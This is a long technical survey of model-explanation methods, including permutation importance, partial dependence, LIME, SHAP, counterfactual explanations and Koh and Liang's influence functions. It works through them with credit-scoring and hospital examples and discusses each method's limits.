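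A linear model shows why shuffling handles duplicate inputs better than deletion. If an input has the coefficient $w$ in a least-squares fit, shuffling it raises the average squared error by $2w^2V$, where $V$ is the input's variance. Suppose we add an exact copy of the input and the model splits the coefficient equally between the two. Deleting either one and retraining leaves the error unchanged, because the other takes on the full coefficient, so both look unimportant. Shuffling either one raises the error by $2(w/2)^2V$, a quarter of the earlier figure, so this method understates the importance of each but still detects both.

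Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy, over many cases with known outcomes, depends on having the right values of an input. An auditor could use it to find out whether a credit model relies on postcode, but not why the model refused a particular applicant. The result also depends on which of the many good models the analyst fitted.

### Cox, Efron and a credit scorer reply

The journal printed several replies with Breiman's paper. In one, David Cox wanted to start from a question or a scientific hypothesis rather than from data, and pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. His example was the effect on US cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed about such cases but thought Cox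 was defending data models to the exclusion of everything else.

Efron wrote that the paper seemed, even on a second look, to argue for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He said that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causes. He also asked in what sense input 12, 17 or 19 was "important". Breiman replied that the question had puzzled him for some time and that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition. He said he would have more confidence in the inputs a model identified as important if the model predicted well.

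A post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) interprets Cox and Efron as asking for causal knowledge that prediction alone does not supply. In lending, for example, a model may score people with store cards lower because such people defaulted more often in the past. Cancelling her store card would not necessarily make Aisha a safer borrower. Permutation importance can't show whether it would, because it would be the same either way.

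The reply closest to Aisha's case came from Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. He had compared scorecards that used between 27 and 36 facts about a customer and found that they all performed equally well on the test data. The smallest slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Hoadley's clients insisted on models they could interpret, and the company sometimes needed approval from lawyers and regulators before it could use one. He liked permutation importance but doubted that it showed much, since you could always build an equally accurate model without the supposedly important input. If he was right, the conflict between accuracy and interpretability was weaker in credit scoring than Breiman thought.

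### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced gradient boosting, which builds the kind of model that turned Aisha down, together with tools for interpreting the results. One of them is partial dependence. The analyst sets everybody's debt to the same amount, say £5,000, leaves their other details alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. Repeating this for £10,000, £15,000 and so on gives a curve. If $x_{i,\mathrm{rest}}$ stands for person $i$'s other inputs, the height of the curve at the value $v$ is

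$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,\mathrm{rest}}).$$

The curve shows how the average prediction for a population changes with one input, including the direction of the change, which permutation importance does not show. But the average can hide opposing effects. If more debt lowers the score by 10 points for half of the people and raises it by 10 for the other half, the curve is flat. The method may also run the model on very unlikely combinations of inputs, such as a student with a very large mortgage.

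Friedman's paper used robust statistics to train a model but not to explain it. One of his training algorithms used Huber's loss so that a few extreme outcomes could not dominate the fit.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), a method designed to explain one prediction at a time, for any model, using only its inputs and outputs. It relies on the fact that a model with no simple overall description may still behave almost linearly near one case, just as a small piece of a curve often looks straight. LIME works in five steps.

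1. Describe the case as a list of recognisable parts, each of which can be present or absent. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make several thousand altered copies by removing randomly chosen parts. In a photograph, removing a patch means greying it out.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
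5. Select at most $K$ parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit a weighted linear model to those parts.

The objective behind these steps is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $G$ is a family of simple models, and $z'$ lists the parts present in the altered copy $z$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the predictions of the simple model $g$ differ from those of $f$ on copies close to $x$. The distance $D$ and width $\sigma$ determine which copies count as close. The penalty $\Omega$ is zero for up to $K$ parts and infinite for more, which keeps the explanation short enough for the reader to understand.

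A loan score with two inputs is small enough to work by hand. Suppose that the score is 50 with no information about the applicant, 60 with income alone, 30 with debt alone and 35 with both. Count distance so that $D^2$ is the number of missing inputs, and set $\sigma = 1$. The full application then has a weight of 1, the two with one input missing have 0.37 each, and the empty one has 0.14. The best-fitting linear model is

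$$g = 52.7 + 6.3\,z_{\text{income}} - 23.7\,z_{\text{debt}},$$

where each $z$ is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent. For the full application this gives 35.4 instead of 35. The fit cannot be perfect, because income adds 10 points to an empty application and only 5 to one that already includes the debt, and a linear model has room for just one number. A very narrow width would give +5 for income and −25 for debt, and a very wide one +7.5 and −22.5. The black box is the same throughout, and only the analyst's idea of "near" has changed.

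LIME identifies the few parts of an input whose weighted sum best approximates the model's output on altered versions of that input. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words, at most ten, each prediction used. On average, it recovered more than 90% of those words. They noted that no set of image patches can explain a model that calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, and that no linear explanation will be faithful if the model curves sharply even close to the input being explained.

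### Huskies, wolves and newsgroup headers

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed model to tell wolves from huskies. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

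They then showed ten of the model's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the model called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which patches LIME had picked out. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

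| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than twice as many students found the fault after seeing the explanations. But everyone saw the same ten photographs twice, and no comparison group saw them again without LIME, so some of the change may have come from the second look. A patch of snow also makes this fault obvious, while a credit model's reliance on a misleading combination of income and postcode would be harder to catch.

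A less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to how faults turn up in practice. A model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. Most of the online workers who saw the explanations correctly picked the second version, even though the first had the higher test accuracy.

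In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no training in machine learning to mark words that the model should not use. After three rounds, which took each worker just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained models did much better on the web pages. The explanations were useful because the marked words were deleted and the model was retrained. A refused loan applicant who spots a similarly irrelevant reason has to persuade the bank to remove it and retrain its model.

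### SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen LIME's distance weights by judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that one choice of weights makes LIME calculate Shapley values. They called their method SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". In Shapley's terms, the inputs are players, and the payoff they divide is the difference between this applicant's score and the score with no information about the applicant.

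Lipovetsky and Conklin had already applied Shapley values to regression in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied them to individual predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, extended Štrumbelj's approach to cover LIME and other methods.

In the loan example, the score falls from 50 to 35, and the explanation has to divide this change of −15 between income and debt. Either input can be revealed first.

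| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = +10 | 35 − 60 = −25 |
| Debt, then income | 35 − 30 = +5 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Average | +7.5 | −22.5 |

There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's rule averages each input's contribution over both. Income gets +7.5 and debt −22.5, which add up to −15.

With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs, $S$ a set of inputs already revealed, and $v(S)$ the score when only those are available. Then

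$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change when input $j$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. With two inputs, both fractions are one half.

Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three properties. Local accuracy requires the base score and the contributions to add up to the model's output. The Shapley values in the example do so (50 + 7.5 − 22.5 = 35), whereas LIME's explanation gave 35.4. Missingness requires anything absent from the case to have a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that an input's contribution not fall if the model changes so that, whatever other inputs are present, the input counts for at least as much as before. They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties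 among explanations that consist of a base score plus one number per input. The proof builds on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young.

The number of combinations doubles with each input, so 20 inputs already have 1,048,576. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, but replaces LIME's weights with

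$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs and $|z'|$ the number present. The weight is infinite when all inputs or none are present, which forces the explanation to match the model exactly at both ends. With 15 inputs, a combination with just one present counts 1,716 times as much as one with seven, and exactly as much as one with fourteen. LIME, by contrast, gives nearly empty combinations little weight because they are far from the actual case. A later version, Tree SHAP, deals with models made of decision trees.

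### What it means to leave an input out

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the "30 for debt alone" in the loan example needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the average score of people who have this applicant's debt. That average is hard to estimate, so they also allowed two shortcuts. One keeps the applicant's debt and fills in incomes from the whole population, which treats income and debt as unrelated. The other keeps the applicant's debt and uses the average income.

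These can give different explanations of the same prediction. For example, a model might give 10 points for a high income and 0 otherwise, ignoring home ownership. Half of the population has a high income, and exactly those people own homes. An applicant with a high income and a home scores 10, compared with an average of 5.

Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, knowing that the applicant owns a home is as informative as knowing the income, because every homeowner scores 10. Each input therefore gets +2.5. If the analyst instead fills in incomes from the whole population, knowing only that the applicant owns a home leaves the average score at 5, so income gets +5 and home ownership gets 0. The second answer correctly shows that the model uses only income, but getting it requires running the model on homeowners with low incomes, who don't exist in this population.

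If the input were race instead of home ownership, the choice of how to treat absent inputs could determine whether race appears in an explanation at all. The uniqueness proof does not settle this choice, because it assumes the analyst has already made it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes filling in absent inputs from the whole population as widely used.

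Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own explanations. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 otherwise. Shapley's rule gives each symptom +1 when both are present. In another, three men answered five, four and zero questions correctly, and the best score earned the group five dollars. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and $0 respectively. The answers from 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second agreed much better with SHAP than with competing methods. This is evidence that Shapley values match common ideas of fair credit in models that people already understand, but the study did not ask anyone to find an error in a model or dispute a decision.

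SHAP divides the gap between one applicant's score and the average score among the inputs, giving equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be revealed. It leaves debt out by averaging over possible debt values, which differs from setting debt to zero, so a contribution of −22.5 for debt does not mean that paying off the debt would raise the score by 22.5. The contribution also doesn't show how far the debt would have to fall for the bank to approve the loan. More broadly, *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that feature attribution methods cannot all be measuring the same thing, because they often disagree even though each is presented as showing which inputs are "important". Researchers who tested LIME and SHAP after 2017 found other failures, including ways to manipulate both.

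### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues explained a decision by naming facts without which the model would have decided differently, rather than by dividing credit among inputs. They drew an analogy to a condition in the theory of knowledge, that a person would not believe a statement if it were false. In their example, a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000.

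Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the parameters. To find a counterfactual, the computer keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the applicant's details, solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the real application, $x'$ the altered one, $y'$ the output the applicant wanted and $d$ a distance. The first term favours an $x'$ whose output is close to $y'$, and the second favours an $x'$ close to the real application. The computer solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals, which may be more useful than one.

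A distance has to say how many pounds of income are worth a pound of debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposes

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, the median distance of people's values from their median. For the measurements 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the 36 were 3,600, whereas the standard deviation is already 14.6. Wachter and colleagues chose it partly because outliers have little effect on it, so here a robust statistic does enter an explanation, though only as a unit of measurement.

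The units used to measure distance can affect which change the explanation names. Suppose the bank would approve the loan if income rose by £15,000 or if debt fell by £4,000. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, the distances are 1.5 and 0.8, so the explanation names debt, which has the smaller distance. If other people's debts varied less, with a deviation of £2,000, the distance for debt would be 2 and the explanation would name income, even though the applicant and the model were the same.

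Adding up plain distances instead of squared ones also keeps explanations short. Squaring makes two half-unit changes add up to less than one whole-unit change, so the computer tends to alter every input slightly. Without squaring, the totals are equal, and spreading the change has no advantage.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. Their first distance ignored the inputs' different scales and gave absurd answers, including an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. It also set race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3. They then tried race at 0 and at 1 separately, kept the nearer solution and measured distance with the median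 absolute deviation. For one black student, the new solution raised the exam score from 28.0 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white.

The computer treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. In practice, a new job that raises an applicant's income also resets their time with their current employer, so an applicant who follows the advice may be refused again. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* accepts this limit because an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public, and because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes without such a model.

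Bordt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual explanation answers a clearer question than feature attribution does: what would have had to be different for another decision? A refused applicant might ask this. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if every application closer to the real one would also have failed. Search methods often return a weak counterfactual, which gets a different decision but may not be the nearest input that does. The applicant may then aim for £45,000 when £40,000 would have been enough.

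The employer that rejected Kenji could avoid mentioning race by choosing another true explanation. In the law-school test, some explanations omitted race even though nobody had chosen to leave it out. The explanations for both black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network treated them differently because of it. The explanations for the three white students mentioned only the exam, although the same network had scored them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* concludes that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover systematic bias. That analysis requires access to decisions about many people, and a refused applicant has only their own.

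## 2017: Influence functions are applied to neural networks

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, computer scientists at Stanford University, asked how a model's prediction would change if one of its training examples had been missing. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations cannot answer this, because they take the trained model as given. Koh and Liang used the influence function from robust statistics and reduced the computation it required enough to apply it to models with many parameters. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2017.

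Machine-learning researchers had made little use of influence functions before 2017. Statisticians had developed them on small problems, such as one in Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper with 24 cases and 10 coefficients. The calculation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models, and the theory assumes a kind of loss that neural networks do not have.

### Adding weight to one training example

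The loss on a single training example $z$ is $\ell(z,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $L(\theta)$ is the average loss over all $n$ training examples, and $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters that minimize $L$. The gradient $\nabla L$, which lists how fast $L$ rises as each parameter increases, is zero at $\hat\theta$.

Now give one example a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new best parameters $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$, so at that point

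$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Call the change in the parameters $\Delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $L$, which says how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Because the gradient was zero at $\hat\theta$, a small step $\Delta$ makes it approximately $H\Delta$. The gradient for $z$ hardly changes over such a short step, so

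$$H\Delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The predicted change in the parameters is then $\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$.

The mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 is a model with one parameter, trained with the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. At $\theta = 10$, the gradient for the measurement 36 is $10-36=-26$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so $H = 1$. As the weight on 36 increases, $\theta$ therefore changes at a rate of 26, and the predicted effect of removing 36 is $-26/5 = -5.2$, as in the classical calculation.

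Koh and Liang wanted the effect on a prediction, so they added one more step. The loss on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ changes only because the parameters change, and the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying this by $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in the test loss if $z$ were removed. The example was helpful for that test case if the loss would rise and harmful if it would fall.

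Suppose the test case is a new measurement of 4. Its loss is $\tfrac12(4-10)^2 = 18$ and its gradient is 6, so the estimated change in loss from removing 36 is $6 \times (-5.2) = -31.2$. This is impossible, because a loss of 18 cannot fall by more than 18. The actual change is −17.9. The estimate has the right sign but is far off in size, because the method assumes a tiny change and removing 36 takes away a fifth of the data.

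The same derivation covers edits to a training example. Moving a little weight from the old version to the new one changes the parameters at a rate of $-H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(z_{\text{new}},\hat\theta) - \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big)$ per unit of weight. A lender with a suitable model could use this to estimate how an applicant's score would differ if an earlier borrower were recorded as having repaid instead of defaulted.

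### Training loss and the resistance of the other data

For logistic regression with two possible labels, written as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, the predicted change in test loss from removing $z$ is

$$\frac1n\; y\,y_{\text{test}}\; q\,q_{\text{test}}\; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong label for the training example, and $q_{\text{test}}$ is the same for the test case.

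The factor $q$ gives more weight to borrowers with a higher training loss. Suppose two earlier borrowers both repaid, and the model put the first one's chance of repayment at 90% and the second's at 10%. Their values of $q$ are 0.1 and 0.9, so the second borrower counts nine times as much, other things being equal. Koh and Liang noted that outliers can dominate a model in this way. Huber and Hampel had the same worry about the mean.

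The factor $H^{-1}$ measures what Koh and Liang called the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing an example lets the parameters shift, but a shift that makes the model worse on many other examples will be small. Suppose a hospital has data on 20,000 patients, of whom 10,000 take insulin and four are young children. If we ignore overlaps between inputs and assume a predicted probability of 50% for every patient, the loss curves 2,500 times as sharply along the insulin parameter as along the child parameter. The same push therefore moves the child parameter 2,500 times as far, because it affects the predictions for so few other patients. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which narrows the gap.

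Koh and Liang tested what happens without these factors on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Without $q$, the formula gave high scores to many examples that had almost no influence. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values, and therefore the product $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$, are never negative. In fact, many of the 7s were harmful, including some that the model treated as very different from the test image. A developer who followed the common practice of looking up the most similar training examples would miss them.

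### Avoiding the inverse of the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. For a million parameters that is a trillion numbers, and inverting the table takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang never compute the table or its inverse. They only need the product

$$s = H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta),$$

which is a list of $p$ numbers. Once they have $s$ for a test case, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one multiplication of two lists.

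Finding $s$ relies on a shortcut from *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) for computing the product $Hv$, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. The shortcut gives $Hv$ exactly, takes about as much computation as one gradient, and avoids writing down $H$. But $s$ itself requires multiplying by the inverse of $H$, and Koh and Liang used two methods that do this using only products with $H$.

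The method of conjugate gradients treats the division as a search for the lowest point of

$$\tfrac12\, t^\top H t - v^\top t.$$

At the lowest point, $Ht = v$, so $t = H^{-1}v$. Each step of the search needs one multiplication by $H$. An exact answer takes $p$ steps, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer. However, every step requires a pass through the whole training set.

Stochastic estimation avoids this by sampling. It comes from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who wanted to speed up training and had no interest in explanation. The method starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

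$$r_j = v + (I-H)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. With one parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v=1$, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching $1/0.5 = 2$. In place of the full $H$, each step uses the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example, which is right on average. Koh and Liang repeat the whole run several times and average the results to reduce the noise.

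The recursion converges only if the curvature is not too large, so Koh and Liang scale the loss down where necessary. It converges slowly where the curvature is small. If $H=0.001$, getting within 1% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the method often needs thousands of steps in practice. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) adds that it may never converge if each step samples too few examples.

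For the MNIST digits, 10 runs of 5,000 steps were enough. Together they took 50,000 single-example calculations, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

### A smooth bowl and a finished search

The derivation assumes that training has reached the parameters with the lowest loss, and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. A strictly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions. Boosted trees like those of Aisha's bank do not fit the formula as it stands, because each tree splits borrowers at thresholds, and a small change in a training example's weight usually leaves a threshold where it is but occasionally makes it jump.

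A neural network's loss has many local minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. At the stopping point, the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian then has negative eigenvalues (curvatures along its main directions), and the quadratic approximation behind the formula has no minimum.

Koh and Liang dealt with this by damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ and so adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a curvature of −0.002 becomes 0.008, and the formula can be used again. But a curvature of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101, so the predicted movement in that direction shrinks about a hundredfold. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, though the developer may have trained the model without such a penalty. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites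 later work showing that such fixes move the answer away from what leave-one-out retraining would give.

Some loss functions have corners, such as the one used to train a support vector machine, a type of classifier. The loss is zero for examples that the machine classifies correctly by a comfortable margin, and increases linearly for the rest. The derivative does not exist at the corner, and the straight parts have no curvature. The median presented a similar problem. Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a smooth curve when computing influence, but did not change the trained model.

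### Checks against retraining

To test the predictions, Koh and Liang removed training examples one at a time, retrained the model, and measured the change in loss on a test image the model had misclassified.

| Model | Examples removed | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ten digits | 500 most influential | Close match |
| Support vector machine, 1s and 7s | 100 most influential | Correlation 0.95 with the corner smoothed, poor without |
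| Small neural network, ten digits | 100 most influential | Correlation 0.86 |

The neural network is the only entry that breaks the convexity assumption. It had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images, because Koh and Liang had to retrain it many times. After 500,000 training steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian needed damping with $\lambda=0.01$. A correlation of 0.86 in these conditions is good evidence that the method can detect real effects when its theoretical assumptions don't hold, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation in the actual changes unexplained. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, since it would be the same if all of them were half as large.

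After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for another 30,000 steps instead of starting again. As Breiman had found, different random starting values alone can lead to a different network, so a fresh start could have changed the loss for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Continuing from the old parameters avoids that noise, but it doesn't show what the model would have been if it had been trained without the image from the start.

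Even for logistic regression, the close match depends on having plenty of data. The digits model had about seven training images per parameter. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples. They corrected most of this error by restoring the denominator $1-h_i$ from Cook's formula, with the leverage $h_i$ adapted to logistic regression.

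### Four children in a hospital dataset

In their most persuasive application, Koh and Liang planted a fault in medical data and tried to trace it. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a diabetic patient would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features and data on 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the others, which raised the readmission rate among those left from one in eight to three in four, and the model misclassified many children in the test set.

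The fault was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang picked a random child the model had misclassified and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children remaining in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth pushed it the right way. Applying the formula for edits to these four records showed that the child feature accounted for much of their influence.

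Logistic regression is interpretable by some researchers' definitions, but reading the model's coefficients did not expose the problem. The coefficients show how much being a child affects the prediction, but not that the model learned this from four patients. However, Koh and Liang knew what they were looking for and started from a child whom the model had misclassified. A hospital would first have to notice that its model was failing on children.

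### Fish, dogs and spam

Two models can make the same correct prediction for different reasons. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a support vector machine that used raw pixels, and the other was Inception v3, a large image-recognition network, with every layer frozen except the last. They chose a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly.

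For the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test photograph, to almost nothing for images that looked very different. Nearby fish helped the prediction and nearby dogs hurt it. For the network, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded that the network had picked up what is distinctive about clownfish, while the support vector machine matched superficial patterns. The contrast in distances supports their claim about the support vector machine, but their claim about the network rests on the two most helpful images for one photograph, which is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

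Freezing all but the last layer turns training into logistic regression on features that the network computes. The loss is then convex, so the theory applies. The hospital and spam models were also logistic regressions. Although the title refers to black-box predictions, the only network tested with all its layers trained was the one with 2,616 parameters.

The spam experiment was closest to Cook's intended use, telling an analyst which rows to check. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and simulated a reviewer who inspects emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. They ranked the emails by $\mathcal{I}(z,z)$, the influence of each email on its own loss. This estimates how much worse the model would do on an email if that email were left out of the training data. A mislabeled email often scores high because the rest of the data supports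 the other label and only the email itself supports the wrong one.

Over 40 repetitions, a reviewer following this ranking found the flipped labels faster than one who checked the emails with the highest training loss or picked emails at random. The test favours this method, though, because the labels were flipped at random. If one person had marked every newsletter as spam, the wrong labels would be consistent with one another, and each would have less influence on its own loss.

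The same mathematics can be used to corrupt training data. For 57% of the test photographs they targeted, Koh and Liang could reverse the frozen network's prediction by changing a single training photograph too slightly for anyone to see.

### A counterfactual about training

Wachter's counterfactual explanations change facts about the applicant, such as giving them a higher income or a smaller debt. An influence score instead estimates how much higher or lower the loss on the applicant's case would have been if a particular earlier borrower had been left out of the training set. It does not show which facts about the applicant mattered, or whether the earlier borrower's record was accurate or relevant.

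The formula as Koh and Liang wrote it also requires the correct answer for the test case, because it measures the effect on the loss. If a bank refuses a mortgage, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank could instead measure the effect on the applicant's predicted score, which only requires replacing the first gradient. It would then know which earlier borrowers lowered the score, but not whether those borrowers made the score less accurate.

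Computing influence requires the model's parameters, its loss function and all of the training data. The developers have these, and they can act on the result by correcting a label, collecting data on more children or retraining the model. A refused loan applicant can do none of that, and the lender could not simply send her the records of the most influential borrowers, since those contain other people's finances. An auditor with access to the data could use the hospital method to show that a model's treatment of some group depends on a handful of cases.

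Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who built or used machine-learning systems, mostly in fields such as health care and recruitment. None of them used this kind of explanation, and most had not heard of it. The developers liked the idea because they spent much of their time on faulty data. A doctor was curious to see similar past cases to help judge when to trust a prediction, but had no time to study them. Nguyen and colleagues did not interview anyone affected by a decision, such as a patient or a job applicant.

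One developer in that study doubted that any single example would matter much in a large dataset, and wanted answers about whole collections of data. Koh and Liang had already noted that such answers were missing.

### Removing whole groups

Koh and Liang ended by asking how a subpopulation, such as the patients from one hospital, affects a model. They left the question open because influence functions depend on the model not changing much. Simply adding up the scores of the individual examples can give a badly wrong answer.

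In the regression with two copies of the point (10,0), removing both raises the slope by 1.25. The influence function predicts a change of 0.026 for each copy, or 0.052 for the pair, which is too small by a factor of 24. This is because each copy's score is calculated with the other copy still in the data, where it keeps the slope low.

The summed scores did better on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples from logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital, spam and dog-and-fish data. They made many of the groups hard cases by choosing similar or highly influential examples. The summed scores usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. An auditor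 could therefore use them to find out which hospital's patients affected the model most, but not how much the model would change without those patients. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the ranking was so accurate, and they constructed artificial data on which it fails.

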